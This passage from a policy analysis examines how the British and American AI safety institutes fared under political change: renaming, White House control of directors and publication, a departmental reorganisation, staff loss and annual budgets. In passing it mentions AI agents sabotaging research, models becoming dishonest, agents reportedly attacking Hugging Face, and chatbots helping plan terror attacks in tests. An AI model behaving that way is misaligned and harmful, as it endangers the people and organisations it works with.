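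Canada is the most informative of them for alignment research. Justin Trudeau's government opened the Canadian institute in November 2024, four months before Mark Carney replaced him. Carney appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who said he wanted less emphasis on warnings and regulation. His tone was similar to Lutnick's, yet in July 2025 the Canadian institute became a partner in Britain's Alignment Project. But Carney and Trudeau belong to the same party, so this was a milder test than the change from Biden to Trump.

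Japan founded its institute in February 2024 under Fumio Kishida, and it has since worked under Shigeru Ishiba and Sanae Takaichi. All three prime ministers come from the same party. The institute's early publications were guides to evaluating AI systems and to attacking them to find weaknesses. A new prime minister has little reason to interfere with such guides, and writing them takes much less time than research on debate.

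South Korea had the most turbulent political change. Its institute opened in late November 2024, about a week before President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Parliament impeached him in December, and Lee Jae-myung of the opposing party won the presidency in June 2025. The institute survived, perhaps because parliament had since passed an AI law that provides for one. It was too new to have a long research programme at stake, so its survival shows only that an organisation can outlast such a crisis.

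New leaders in these countries did not always rename their institutes. The two governments that did were led by parties that had been in opposition when the institutes began. Lee's government was too, but it kept the name. Three countries are too few to tell whether a change of governing party makes renaming more likely.

### The argument over the security label

Calling alignment research security research makes good political sense, because politicians who dislike talk of AI safety will usually still pay for national security. TRAINS, for example, grew under Trump. In February 2025, the US vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Axios (2025) reported that the American institute's staff had not been invited. Kyle announced the British renaming days later.

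The label can also describe part of the research accurately. Security services already worry about insiders, meaning trusted employees who secretly work against their employer. The institute's safety case for debate deals with a similar problem, an AI agent that sabotages a company's research. Officials who understand insider threats can see why somebody should study this problem without accepting a theory of superintelligence.

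Much of alignment research fits a security remit less well. Security work normally starts with an attacker, but a model may become dishonest without one, through a mistake in its training. A mathematician who studies when small errors overturn an argument would struggle to explain the project to a minister who expects results on weapons and fraud. An institute under pressure to justify its budget could keep its research on controlling AI agents, which resembles ordinary security work, and cut the theory. British publications up to May 2026 give no sign that this happened, though a change in new proposals would take longer to show.

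Secrecy is another problem. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal policy group, told the Associated Press that the Trump administration was treating model safety as a national security matter requiring secrecy and executive discretion. He was worried about consumer protection, privacy and civil rights, but secrecy would also harm alignment research. The theory of debate improved because outsiders could read it and find its flaws, as Beth Barnes did with obfuscated arguments. Tech Policy Press published a related criticism, that a national security approach divides countries and changes their research agendas. Alignment researchers have particular reason to resist such divisions, because a method that makes a model honest in London would be just as useful in Beijing.

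Britain and the United States both gave their institutes a security remit within four months, but alignment research fared differently in each. The most relevant difference between the official texts is that Kyle treated risks from the models themselves as a security matter, while Lutnick asked about covert behaviour only in adversaries' systems. The British institute also already had Irving and a much larger budget, which probably mattered too. The security label therefore seems to protect alignment research when ministers define security broadly enough to include loss of control. In Britain, that definition rests on a speech, a letter and a written statement. No British law requires the institute to study loss of control, so a later minister could drop the subject as easily as Kyle dropped bias.

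## Political control of directors, reporting lines and publication

A government can redirect an institute's research by choosing who leads the institute, whom the staff answer to and which results the public sees, even if the remit and budget stay the same. By most accounts, the Trump administration did all three at the American centre in 2026, while the centre kept the same list of tasks and yearly allocation. Some of these accounts come from anonymous officials.

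| Month (2026) | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April | The White House removed Collin Burns as director after four days, and Chris Fall replaced him | Widely reported, with no official reason for the removal |
| About April | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre | One unnamed Commerce official |
| May | The Commerce Department deleted its announcement of testing agreements with three companies | Reporters checked the website; unnamed sources said the White House had ordered the deletion |
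| June | Administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models | Unnamed sources |
| July | Fall resigned, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting director | The department confirmed it but gave no reason |
| August | A member of Congress asked Lutnick to explain these events | Published letter |
| October | The White House planned to bring in three of the centre's senior officials | One unnamed White House official |
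| November | The press reported that the centre's officials had been told to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |

### Directors

Burns was an alignment researcher who had led a well-known 2023 study at OpenAI of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and had since worked at Anthropic. According to a Washington Post report cited in Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*, the White House removed him after realising he had worked at Anthropic. The administration was in a dispute with the company at the time. If the report is right, the White House may have ruled out many of the people best able to direct alignment research, because much of the field works or has worked for a few developers.

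Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, so he had experience managing long public research programmes. It is unclear whether he left by choice. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026) wrote both that Fall had resigned and that, according to public reporting, the White House had ousted him.

A short test can be completed between such changes. The Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June. The centre finished its assessment on 8 July and published the main findings on 17 July (CAISI, 2026), when Fall was still director.

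A four-year alignment programme would need its director's support many times, for example to replace staff who leave or to get access to new models. Researchers would have to persuade each new director to support a project that has no results yet. An acting director has less reason to support the programme because he expects to hand over the job, and Raman also has the rest of NIST to run.

The centre's technical leadership has been steadier. Paul Christiano became head of AI safety in April 2024, responsible for overseeing the evaluation of models for national security risks (Cooper, 2024, *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders*). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that he still held the post in July 2026. Two of Transformer's sources said the centre was carrying on with its testing and research as before. An expert who stays can keep some work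 going under several directors. But Christiano's job was to oversee evaluations, and he would have needed support from his superiors to start a large programme on anything else.

### Publication

On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let the centre test new models before release. Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). In June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told the centre to remove the announcement while officials completed an executive order on AI. The article, available in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, also reported that Sean Cairncross, the president's national cyber director, and other officials had told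 the centre to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out the order, though testing continued internally.

The centre published some work after the halt, so the Associated Press overstated the case when it wrote in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". The assessment of GLM-5.2 came out about a month after the halt. On 23 July the centre and the British institute released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and they updated it in August. NIST later listed an item on GLM-5.3, a model released on 14 August, as well as the guidance on AI incidents that followed the centre's change of name. In late October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes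 first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

The halt therefore seems to have been temporary or selective. The model assessments published after June all covered Chinese systems, whereas in late 2024 the old institute and its British counterpart published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. If the restriction now applies mainly to American models, it affects the models that matter most for alignment research, because the centre has early access to them.

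The centre's reports on Chinese models also seem to have stopped covering Communist Party propaganda and censorship. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the centre to study whether these models repeat party positions, and to publish the results "as appropriate". That autumn, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading party narratives as American ones. The centre's full report on GLM-5.2 covers only capabilities, security and safeguards. Khanna complained in August that the centre had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship. Nobody has explained whether it also stopped testing for them, and nobody has announced a change to its instructions.

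NIST had held back finished work before. Near the end of Biden's presidency, it completed a report on a two-day exercise that found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave and exposed weaknesses in NIST's guidance on AI risks. The report stayed unpublished after Trump took office, and MPost's *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025) attributed this to possible conflict with the new administration's policies.

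Secrecy harms alignment research more than it harms testing. Officials can use an unpublished test of hacking ability to protect government networks. But an alignment method is useful only if the companies that train AI systems adopt it, and they have little reason to trust one that outsiders could not check. Other researchers also can't build on work they haven't seen. Secrecy hurts recruitment too, because a young scientist who spends three years at the centre without publishing will find it harder to get the next job.

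Secrecy also weakens the case for dividing a long programme into yearly results. Those results protect the programme's value only if others have access to them when a minister or director stops the work. If the results are still only in the centre's files, outsiders could lose almost as much from an interruption in the fourth year as from one in the first.

There are good reasons to withhold some findings, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals. But a government body can usually remove the dangerous parts and publish the rest. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published covert tests in which four popular chatbots helped to plan terrorist attacks. It left out the prompts, the recipes and which model had produced which plan, as FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable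 terror plans in test* (2026) reported. Much alignment research needs less protection, because a result such as a proof about when honest debaters win would not help a terrorist.

Congress had little power to reverse the halt. On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, wrote to Lutnick. He asked him to justify the departures of Burns and Fall, the deleted announcement and the block on reports, and to reply by 1 September. The letter came from him alone, although the Associated Press wrote that "Congress started asking" about the halt in August. In November the White House was still not answering specific questions about the centre.

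Democrats on another committee wrote in August to Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, about a different research programme. They said that as members of the minority they "lack the ability to compel" testimony (House Science Committee Democrats, 2026). They will gain that ability in January, when their party takes control of both chambers. A hearing could then establish who ordered the halt, but it would come more than six months late.

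### Reporting lines

The centre formally reports to NIST. When Lutnick renamed it in 2025, NIST (2025) told its advisers that the centre would "continue to operate within NIST", and no official announcement has changed this. In October 2026, however, CNA carried a Reuters summary of a story by the news site The Information, in which a White House official said that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to manage the centre jointly with him.

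The November Associated Press report is consistent with this story but does not confirm that the three officials moved. It is unclear who decides if Lutnick and the White House disagree. If the arrangement dates from April, Cairncross was already one of the centre's managers when he told it to stop publishing. That would make his instruction look less like outside interference, although the Wall Street Journal reported that some officials resented his growing influence.

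The reporting line matters because it determines whose questions the researchers answer first. White House staff deal with emergencies, and they had several in the summer of 2026. In June the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks over national security concerns, and in July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked the software company Hugging Face. A two-week test is well suited to such emergencies. Alignment research can almost always be delayed another two weeks, so managers who face one emergency after another may keep postponing it without ever deciding to end it.

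An informal arrangement makes this harder to resist. A researcher with one manager can ask for a decision and refer to it later, but one with a formal manager at NIST and informal ones at the White House may receive conflicting requests, and will probably put the White House first. Kratsios wants the centre to focus on technical standards, and Cairncross has pushed for more attention to security. A long study of honesty in AI systems does not clearly serve either aim.

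### Does closeness to the president help?

Some people told the Associated Press that working nearer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It had little influence while it was further from him. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government blocked the model in June, but its findings had little effect on the decision. Presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders debated the decision among themselves. If the centre's experts had taken part, they might have been able to explain what the tests did and did not establish.

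Kratsios has also asked for more money for the centre. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that he told a hearing in July the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". He wanted to recruit talented people for "tours of duty" testing AI models. That would help with evaluation, but short stints in government are a poor fit for a four-year research programme.

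So far the centre has mostly not gained the prominence it was promised. A national security memo in June left it out of a section on AI threats, even though it already had White House managers by then if the joint management began in April. In July the White House started Gold Eagle, a programme for reporting software vulnerabilities across the government. It named the Commerce Department as a participant but not the centre, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists the other members as the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel chief and a senior Pentagon official, none of whom came from the centre.

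The evidence on funding is weaker. The centre's allocation had not risen by November, but Congress sets it once a year, so a few months of lobbying by Kratsios would not have raised it yet. The plan to move the three officials was also only weeks old. The centre could still get more money, though it would probably go to the testing that Kratsios described.

Closeness to the White House is a risk for long programmes, because advisers there change quickly too. David Sacks, Trump's first AI adviser, gave up the role in March 2026, and Clayton took over as "AI czar" about six months later. A centre that depends on one adviser's support can lose it when that person leaves, even if the president and the commerce secretary stay.

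### The usual safeguards

Governments often protect research by appointing a career director, who is chosen for expertise and keeps the job when political leaders change. The American centre lacks this protection in practice, since the White House could remove Burns within days. Its acting head, Raman, is a presidential appointee who runs NIST.

A scientific integrity policy is a set of rules against changing or suppressing research findings for political reasons. Federal science agencies have had such policies for years, but Trump weakened their independence in May 2025 with an order called *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. It required agencies to return to their pre-Biden policies until they wrote new ones. It also put a political appointee in each agency in charge of handling alleged violations, so a researcher who thought political appointees had buried a report would have to complain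 to a political appointee. The order requires federal science to be transparent and reproducible, which is hard to reconcile with a halt on publication, but there is no public sign that anyone at the centre has used this requirement to object.

Even a strong integrity policy would have limited value for alignment research. Such policies protect existing findings, but they don't normally stop a manager from cancelling the next experiment. They also allow secrecy on national security grounds, and the administration now treats much of AI testing as a national security matter.

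A right to publish would go further. Universities often insist on one in research contracts, where the sponsor may be allowed to review a paper for a fixed period but not to block it. The American centre has no known equivalent. Collaboration has partly made up for this, because a partner who has the results can release them. The British institute could have published its own tests of Kimi K3 if the White House had objected to the joint report.

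### Who controls the British institute

The British institute has also changed directors, with much less disruption. Transformer reported that in September 2025 it appointed an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. By November 2026 Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were in charge. The institute published its paper on automated alignment research between those dates, so having a leader from an intelligence agency did not make the alignment team secretive.

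The British case is also the best evidence that closeness to political leaders can help. In July 2026 Jade Leung was both UK AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. Transformer judged that the institute had more influence across government than its American counterpart, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had credited it with finding several weaknesses in their new models. That month the institute published its results on open-weight models under its own name and announced that it would test Kimi K3 next. Its access to the prime minister did not stop it from publishing, at least while the prime minister wanted its work to be public.

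There is no clear public account of who approves the British institute's reports or what happens if a minister objects to one. The institute is part of a government department, so ministers are ultimately responsible for what it releases. Burnham asked it to publish its warning about the limits of current safety techniques, which suited his campaign for an international agreement. A prime minister who found the same warning inconvenient could have kept the letter private.

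## Departmental reorganisation and the loss of staff

AISI is legally part of its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). On 14 July 2026 the department published a statement of who was accountable for its spending (DSIT, 2026). The statement lists the department's separate public bodies, such as the Met Office and the research funder UKRI, but not AISI. AISI's staff, money and contracts therefore belonged to the department itself. Six days later Andy Burnham became prime minister and abolished the department.

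A reorganisation can slow an institute's research even if nobody involved has thought about that research, whereas a minister who changes the institute's remit usually has some view about it.

### What changes when a department closes

Every British department has an accounting officer, normally its most senior civil servant, who answers personally to Parliament for how it spends public money. The Treasury limits what the department can spend without Treasury approval. Within those limits, DSIT's accounting officer gave spending authority to the directors general, who passed some of it down to directors. When a research unit moves to another department, it leaves this chain of authority, and the new department has to decide who can approve which spending.

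The table lists the main changes. The last column is a judgement about a unit like AISI, because there is no public record of how long each step took there.

| What changes | What the new department has to do | Likely effect on research |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting officer and spending limits | Decide who can approve which purchases | Small for work already under way, larger for new projects |
| Contracts and grants | Take over agreements with suppliers and universities | Small until an agreement needs renewing |
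| Pay | Fit the new arrivals into its own pay rules | Little at first, but worse terms would slow hiring and cause departures |
| IT | Move accounts, files and computing systems | Severe if researchers lose access to data or chips, otherwise small |
| Security clearances | Take responsibility for existing ones and request new ones | Mostly delays new recruits |
| Project approvals | Learn what each project is for | Hardest on projects that have no results yet |

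Computing is the most urgent of these. A team that trains models has to stop as soon as it loses access to its chips, while a mathematician working on debate can carry on without them. Pay matters more over a year or two. Departments set the pay of most of their own staff, and AISI competes with technology companies for technical specialists by paying them extra allowances. If a new department questioned those allowances, researchers with offers from companies would have a reason to leave.

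Approvals probably matter most to a long alignment programme, because new officials, like new directors, have to be persuaded to support a project that has no results yet. Even officials who aren't hostile may delay the work by asking for a new business case, which the researchers then have to write.

While AISI was changing departments, the reorganisation of July 2026 also affected some of the services it needs to vet and recruit staff. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet published on 22 July, announced a new agency to run services including security vetting and civil service recruitment. There is no public evidence on whether recruitment slowed.

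### The British reorganisation of July 2026

DSIT had existed for less than three and a half years. Rishi Sunak created it in February 2023 from parts of two other departments, and in 2025 alone the government announced four more changes to its responsibilities. Shortly before Burnham took office, an unnamed Labour source told the Financial Times that DSIT "needs to be mainstreamed" and had not been "firing on all cylinders", according to Electronic Specifier's *Andy Burnham scraps DSIT in department shakeup*.

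Burnham divided the department three ways. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, digital services and online safety went to the culture department, and AI policy went to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work and supports the prime minister. According to the fact sheet, responsibility for AI strategy, AI in the public sector and AISI "will move" there. The Cabinet Office now lists AISI among its groups.

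AISI also now answers to two ministers. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, works for both the Cabinet Office and the business department. Louise Haigh is the minister for the whole Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026).

The government argued that technology affects everything it does. City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’: Burnham slammed over plans to dismantle tech department* quoted the Cabinet Office minister Ruth Anderson, who told the House of Lords that "we should not see science and technology as an isolated issue". Another Labour peer said that advances in AI required a "whole-of-government approach from the centre", according to Computer Weekly. This is a better argument for moving AISI than for abolishing DSIT, because Burnham could have moved AISI without changing the rest of the department. AISI's warnings concern the intelligence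 agencies, the Home Office and the Foreign Office as well as the technology minister, and a body close to the prime minister can reach all of them.

Unnamed people familiar with the discussions also told City AM that the idea had begun inside the Cabinet Office, which had lost several digital teams to DSIT in 2024. If so, the reorganisation had as much to do with rivalry between departments as with AI. Neither Downing Street nor DSIT would comment.

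### The warnings

Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, objected before the government had confirmed the change. "Reorgs like this basically distract departments for a year," he wrote on X, in a post quoted by Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders* (2026). He counted AISI among the things the department was "visibly delivering". According to Raconteur, Hogarth also warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations.

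Matt Clifford, who had advised both Sunak and Keir Starmer on AI, called the plan "a big mistake" that would tie up senior science and technology officials when the country needed them for "the actual substance". He may have been right about the disruption, but he had an interest in the outcome because he chaired ARIA, a research funder that belonged to DSIT. By September he had also accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic, and the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) raised concerns about this.

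In the House of Lords, Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, made the most direct appeal on AISI's behalf. He said that any such reorganisation would take 12 months, "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models", and asked for reassurance that AISI could keep up its momentum. According to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, Anderson answered by pointing to Narayan's seat at the cabinet table. That seat may help AISI to be heard, but it does not take care of the administrative work of a reorganisation, such as setting up researchers' computer accounts.

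Hogarth and Tarassenko both spoke of a year, while Raconteur mentioned industry estimates of six months. None published a calculation, so these figures are best read as guesses based on experience. The figures are also for departments and organisations in general. When Hogarth posted his warning, the press expected the business department to absorb DSIT. Ben Johnson, a former DSIT adviser, told City AM that science and AI would then have to compete with workers' rights and steel and were "just not going to get a look-in". AISI avoided this by moving to the Cabinet Office.

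AISI's staff also learned their destination sooner than most of their colleagues. The fact sheet named AISI's new department two days after Burnham took office. Two weeks after the announcement, Chi Onwurah's committee was still asking where DSIT's other teams would go. She wrote that the matter concerned "thousands of civil servants", according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026). Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026) noted that, as of 6 August, ministers had still not confirmed the press reports about those teams. Onwurah saw some merit in spreading science and technology across the government, but feared that the receiving departments might lack the capacity to give the work enough attention.

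AISI may not stay where it is. The reorganisation described in the same fact sheet moved several units out of the Cabinet Office to "slim down the centre of government", including those that deal with fraud and the security risks of foreign investment. The Government Digital Service, which builds online public services, began in the Cabinet Office in 2011. Starmer moved it to DSIT, and Burnham then moved it to the culture department. A later prime minister who cared less about AI could move AISI too.

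### What reorganisations cost

According to Raconteur, the Institute for Government, a British think tank, estimates that setting up a new department costs at least £15 million and that lost productivity costs far more. The set-up figure comes from a 2010 study by the institute and the London School of Economics, whose researchers examined earlier reorganisations and interviewed officials who had managed them. The figure is probably too low at today's prices, and it is an imperfect fit for Britain's 2026 reorganisation because Burnham mostly enlarged existing departments.

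Dunlop's *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the same think tank, gives a much higher figure of "hundreds of millions of pounds", which includes new IT, bringing civil servants' salaries into line, and lost productivity. The figures are compatible because the lower one covers only the initial costs, while the higher one is what a large merger can cost in total. Nobody has published an estimate for DSIT's abolition, or for AISI's part in it.

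For research, lost time is a more useful measure than money. If AISI's roughly 100 employees each spent a tenth of their working time on the move for a year, AISI would lose ten person-years of work, which could be as much as a small alignment team does in a year or two. The tenth is an invented figure, and managers would lose much more time than junior researchers.

DSIT's record shows that restructuring can delay ordinary work. In May 2026 its permanent secretary postponed the delivery dates for five parliamentary committee recommendations, on subjects such as old computer systems and AI procurement (Mian, 2026, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary*). He gave restructuring and limited resources as the reasons, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

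### AISI since the move

No one has published a measurement of the move's effect on AISI, but the public evidence is mostly reassuring. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, about six weeks after the reorganisation. By late November it was briefing Burnham directly on the risks of AI systems that build their successors, and he has promised that AISI will publish details of new international standards.

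Two events look less favourable, although neither is clearly a result of the move. In July, a parliamentary committee studying AI and jobs asked to meet AISI, but it got no confirmation until September. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), told AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" (*Business and Trade Committee meeting*). Summer holidays or the change of director could explain the delay just as well as the reorganisation.

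The other event was the partial departure at the end of September of Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, who had played a leading part in building its research teams. The Cabinet Office attributed her decision to personal circumstances. She stayed on as vice-chair and took up a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. Her case shows how much a small institute can depend on one person. She had split her time between AISI and Downing Street since August 2025, so AISI lost its full-time technical leader and its most direct link to Downing Street in the same week.

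This evidence concerns testing, advice and leadership, and shows little about alignment research, because papers published in autumn 2026 probably report work done before the move. Better evidence would be the number of resignations and unfilled posts at AISI, and its average time to hire, in the year before July 2026 and the year after, with separate figures for the alignment team. A parliamentary committee could ask for these figures.

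### Who leaves first

Reorganisations tend to drive out the people a research team most needs to keep. CNews' *Британскую госслужбу цифровых услуг отфутболивают в третье по счету ведомство* (2026) reports comments on the Government Digital Service by Laura Gilbert, who used to run data science at 10 Downing Street. She said that when nobody explains a change to technical staff, they become unhappy and start looking for other jobs, and the best of them find one very quickly. As far as she knew, nobody had consulted the leaders of the digital teams before their earlier move to DSIT.

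Gilbert was drawing on her experience rather than data, but her argument applies strongly to alignment researchers. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Anthropic and OpenAI have offices there. A good researcher at AISI could join one of them without moving house, and would probably earn more.

The American centre has stayed inside NIST, so its losses in 2025 had a different cause. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February, soon after Donald Trump took office. His administration was then dismissing "probationary" employees across the government, who are in their first year or two in a job and have little legal protection. Press reports that month mentioned nearly 500 dismissals at NIST. In early March NIST dismissed about 70 people, though it is unclear how many worked on AI. Such a policy is particularly dangerous for a new research centre. This one was little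 more than a year old, so almost everyone it had hired from outside the government was a recent recruit.

Elections also lead experienced officials to leave by choice. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government*, by Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis, uses federal personnel records from 1988 to 2011 to compare departures across the electoral cycle and between agencies with different political leanings. Senior career staff left at higher rates when a new president took office, particularly from agencies whose leanings differed from the president's. Some officials one level down seem to have stayed longer, perhaps because they hoped to fill the vacancies.

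Few alignment researchers are senior executives, so the study does not predict how many of them will resign after an election. It applies mainly to their managers, who are more likely to leave just as a new government is deciding what to keep.

### The agriculture precedent

The best-documented loss of government researchers in recent years happened at the US Department of Agriculture. In 2019 it moved most jobs at two of its agencies from Washington to the Kansas City area, about 1,500 kilometres away. One agency, the Economic Research Service, studies farming and food, and the other, the National Institute of Food and Agriculture, gives grants to scientists. The department gave staff about a month to decide whether to move. By the July deadline, nearly two thirds of the roughly 400 employees told to move had refused or not replied.

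The Government Accountability Office examined the results in a report published at the end of 2022. The economists produced fewer of their main reports, and the grants agency took longer to process its awards. Within about two years, staff numbers and output at both agencies had largely recovered, but most employees were new and had much less experience of the agencies' work than the people they had replaced.

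Changing departments within London is far less disruptive than moving halfway across a continent, so AISI should expect much smaller losses. The more useful lesson is that headcount and output don't measure lost knowledge. A minister who looked only at those figures for the agricultural agencies in 2021 would have concluded that the agencies had recovered. An AI institute could likewise have as many staff and published tests as before, despite having lost everyone who knew why its alignment team had abandoned an earlier approach.

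### Small teams and short appointments

Small teams are more likely than large laboratories to lose all their knowledge of a subject when staff leave. Suppose that each researcher has a 30% chance of leaving in the year after a reorganisation, again an invented figure, and that they decide independently. If only one person understands a subject, the institute has a 30% chance of losing that knowledge. The chance falls to 9% with two people and to about 0.2% with five. An institute with six subjects has an 88% chance of losing at least one completely if it has one expert in each, and a chance of between 1% and 2% if it has five in each.

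The calculation understates the risk to larger teams, because colleagues do not decide independently whether to leave. They work under the same managers and hear the same rumours, and a company that hires one of them may soon hire another. Even so, a large laboratory can usually move someone over from a neighbouring team. The American centre has little room to do this. Its allocation is about $10 million a year, around an eighth of AISI's budget, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV.

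Short appointments, such as the "tours of duty" that Kratsios wants for the American centre, make the loss of staff a permanent problem. If every researcher stayed for two years and start dates were evenly spread, the average researcher would have one year's experience in the job. Nobody who began a four-year programme would be there for its second half. If each person also needed six months to learn the work and spent the last three months looking for another job, only 15 of the 24 months would be fully productive.

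Tours of duty still have advantages. They let a government hire people who would never accept a permanent civil service job, and those people bring recent knowledge of how companies train their models, which an institute cannot get from published papers. A long alignment programme could use such visitors, but it would need a few permanent researchers to choose the questions, keep a record of failed approaches and overlap with each new arrival. Those permanent researchers would need protection from easy dismissal by a new minister, and pay that did not depend on an exception the next department might refuse to renew.

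## Annual budgets and multi-year research

A permanent researcher needs a salary in every year of a programme, but Congress decides the American centre's budget one year at a time. The British institute has a spending plan that runs to March 2030, although ministers can change it.

### The American system

The federal fiscal year starts on 1 October, so fiscal 2027 began in October 2026. The table shows the steps from the president's budget proposal to the point when an agency can spend the money.

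| Step | What happens | How a four-year programme can lose its money |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The president proposes a budget | The president can propose a cut or leave the programme out |
| Authorisation | Congress passes a law that permits a programme and may name a sum for it | Congress may never vote the money |
| Appropriation | Congress votes the money, usually for one year, in one of 12 spending bills | The programme needs four favourable votes in a row |
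| Stopgap | If the bills are late, Congress extends roughly the previous year's spending for some weeks or months | Increases have to wait, and agencies usually cannot start new projects |
| Shutdown | If there is no stopgap either, agencies without money send most of their staff home | Experiments stop and staff look for other jobs |
| Withholding | The president delays or refuses to spend money that Congress has voted | The money arrives late or expires |

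The centre went through most of these steps in fiscal 2026. MeriTalk reported that the Trump administration asked Congress to cut NIST's budget by $325 million, and that a House panel instead raised it by nearly $123 million. The fiscal year then began with a 43-day shutdown and a stopgap. The shutdown was the longest in American history, according to NerdWallet's *Lame-Duck Congress Faced With Averting Another Shutdown*. Trump signed the bill funding the Commerce Department on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Final FY2026 NASA/NOAA Appropriations Bill Clears Senate, White House is Next* (2026). FedScoop reported that the centre got $10 million, the same as in fiscal 2024 and 2025.

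The president's request was therefore a poor guide to the result. The administration had also wanted to cut the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, by 57%. Congress cut it by about 4%, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. Researchers had to wait about eight months to find out, and some would have been looking for other jobs by then.

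The 2026 deal gave NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research, but only "up to" $10 million of that for the centre, according to passages quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. NIST could therefore spend less than $10 million on the centre without defying Congress. MeriTalk reported that the same deal barred agencies from cutting a programme's staff or funding by more than 5% without congressional approval. This probably protects programmes that Congress has named, but would do little for an alignment project that exists only in the centre's internal plans.

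Withholding threatens the centre less than it threatens many other bodies. A 1974 law lets the president freeze money for 45 days while asking Congress to cancel it. In August 2025 Trump asked to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid so late in the financial year that the money would expire before the 45 days ended, a tactic known as a "pocket rescission". Democrats want the next spending deal to restrict the tactic, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). It does not work on NIST's research money, which has no expiry date. That money stays available "until expended", a phrase that the House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026) repeats for fiscal 2027. The White House could still delay the money, which would hurt a centre with few reserves.

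At the start of December 2026, the centre had no settled budget for fiscal 2027. The House committee's bill gives NIST's research account $1 billion, but reserves about $275 million of that for local projects chosen by members of Congress. Its NIST section specifies no amount for the centre. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on 12 November. By the end of that month, none of the 12 annual spending bills had become law, as IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits* reported. A stopgap was keeping agencies at largely 2026 levels until 11 December, which meant about $10 million a year for the centre. The bill that would establish the centre in law authorises $20 million, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

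Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, quoted a Republican senator who expected another stopgap until February or March. In that case, the centre's director might not learn the fiscal 2027 budget until almost half the year had passed. If Congress passed nothing by 11 December, the government would have its third funding lapse of 2026. The first two did not affect the centre, because the Commerce Department already had its money for the year.

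### The British system

British governments usually set departments' budgets for several years at once, in a spending review. The 2025 review covered research spending from April 2026 to March 2030 and included £240 million for UK AISI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. UK AISI had £66 million in 2025/26 and was to get £60 million in each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). The department described this as enough to maintain current operations, but if prices rise by 2% a year, the budget for 2029/30 will buy about 16% less than the one for 2025/26.

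A four-year spending plan would cover a four-year programme, which is more than the American system offers, but a new spending review can replace the plan. The 2019 and 2020 reviews set most budgets for only one year, because of Brexit and the pandemic respectively. Under the schedule the Treasury announced in 2024, the next review is due in 2027, when UK AISI's plan will still have more than two years to run.

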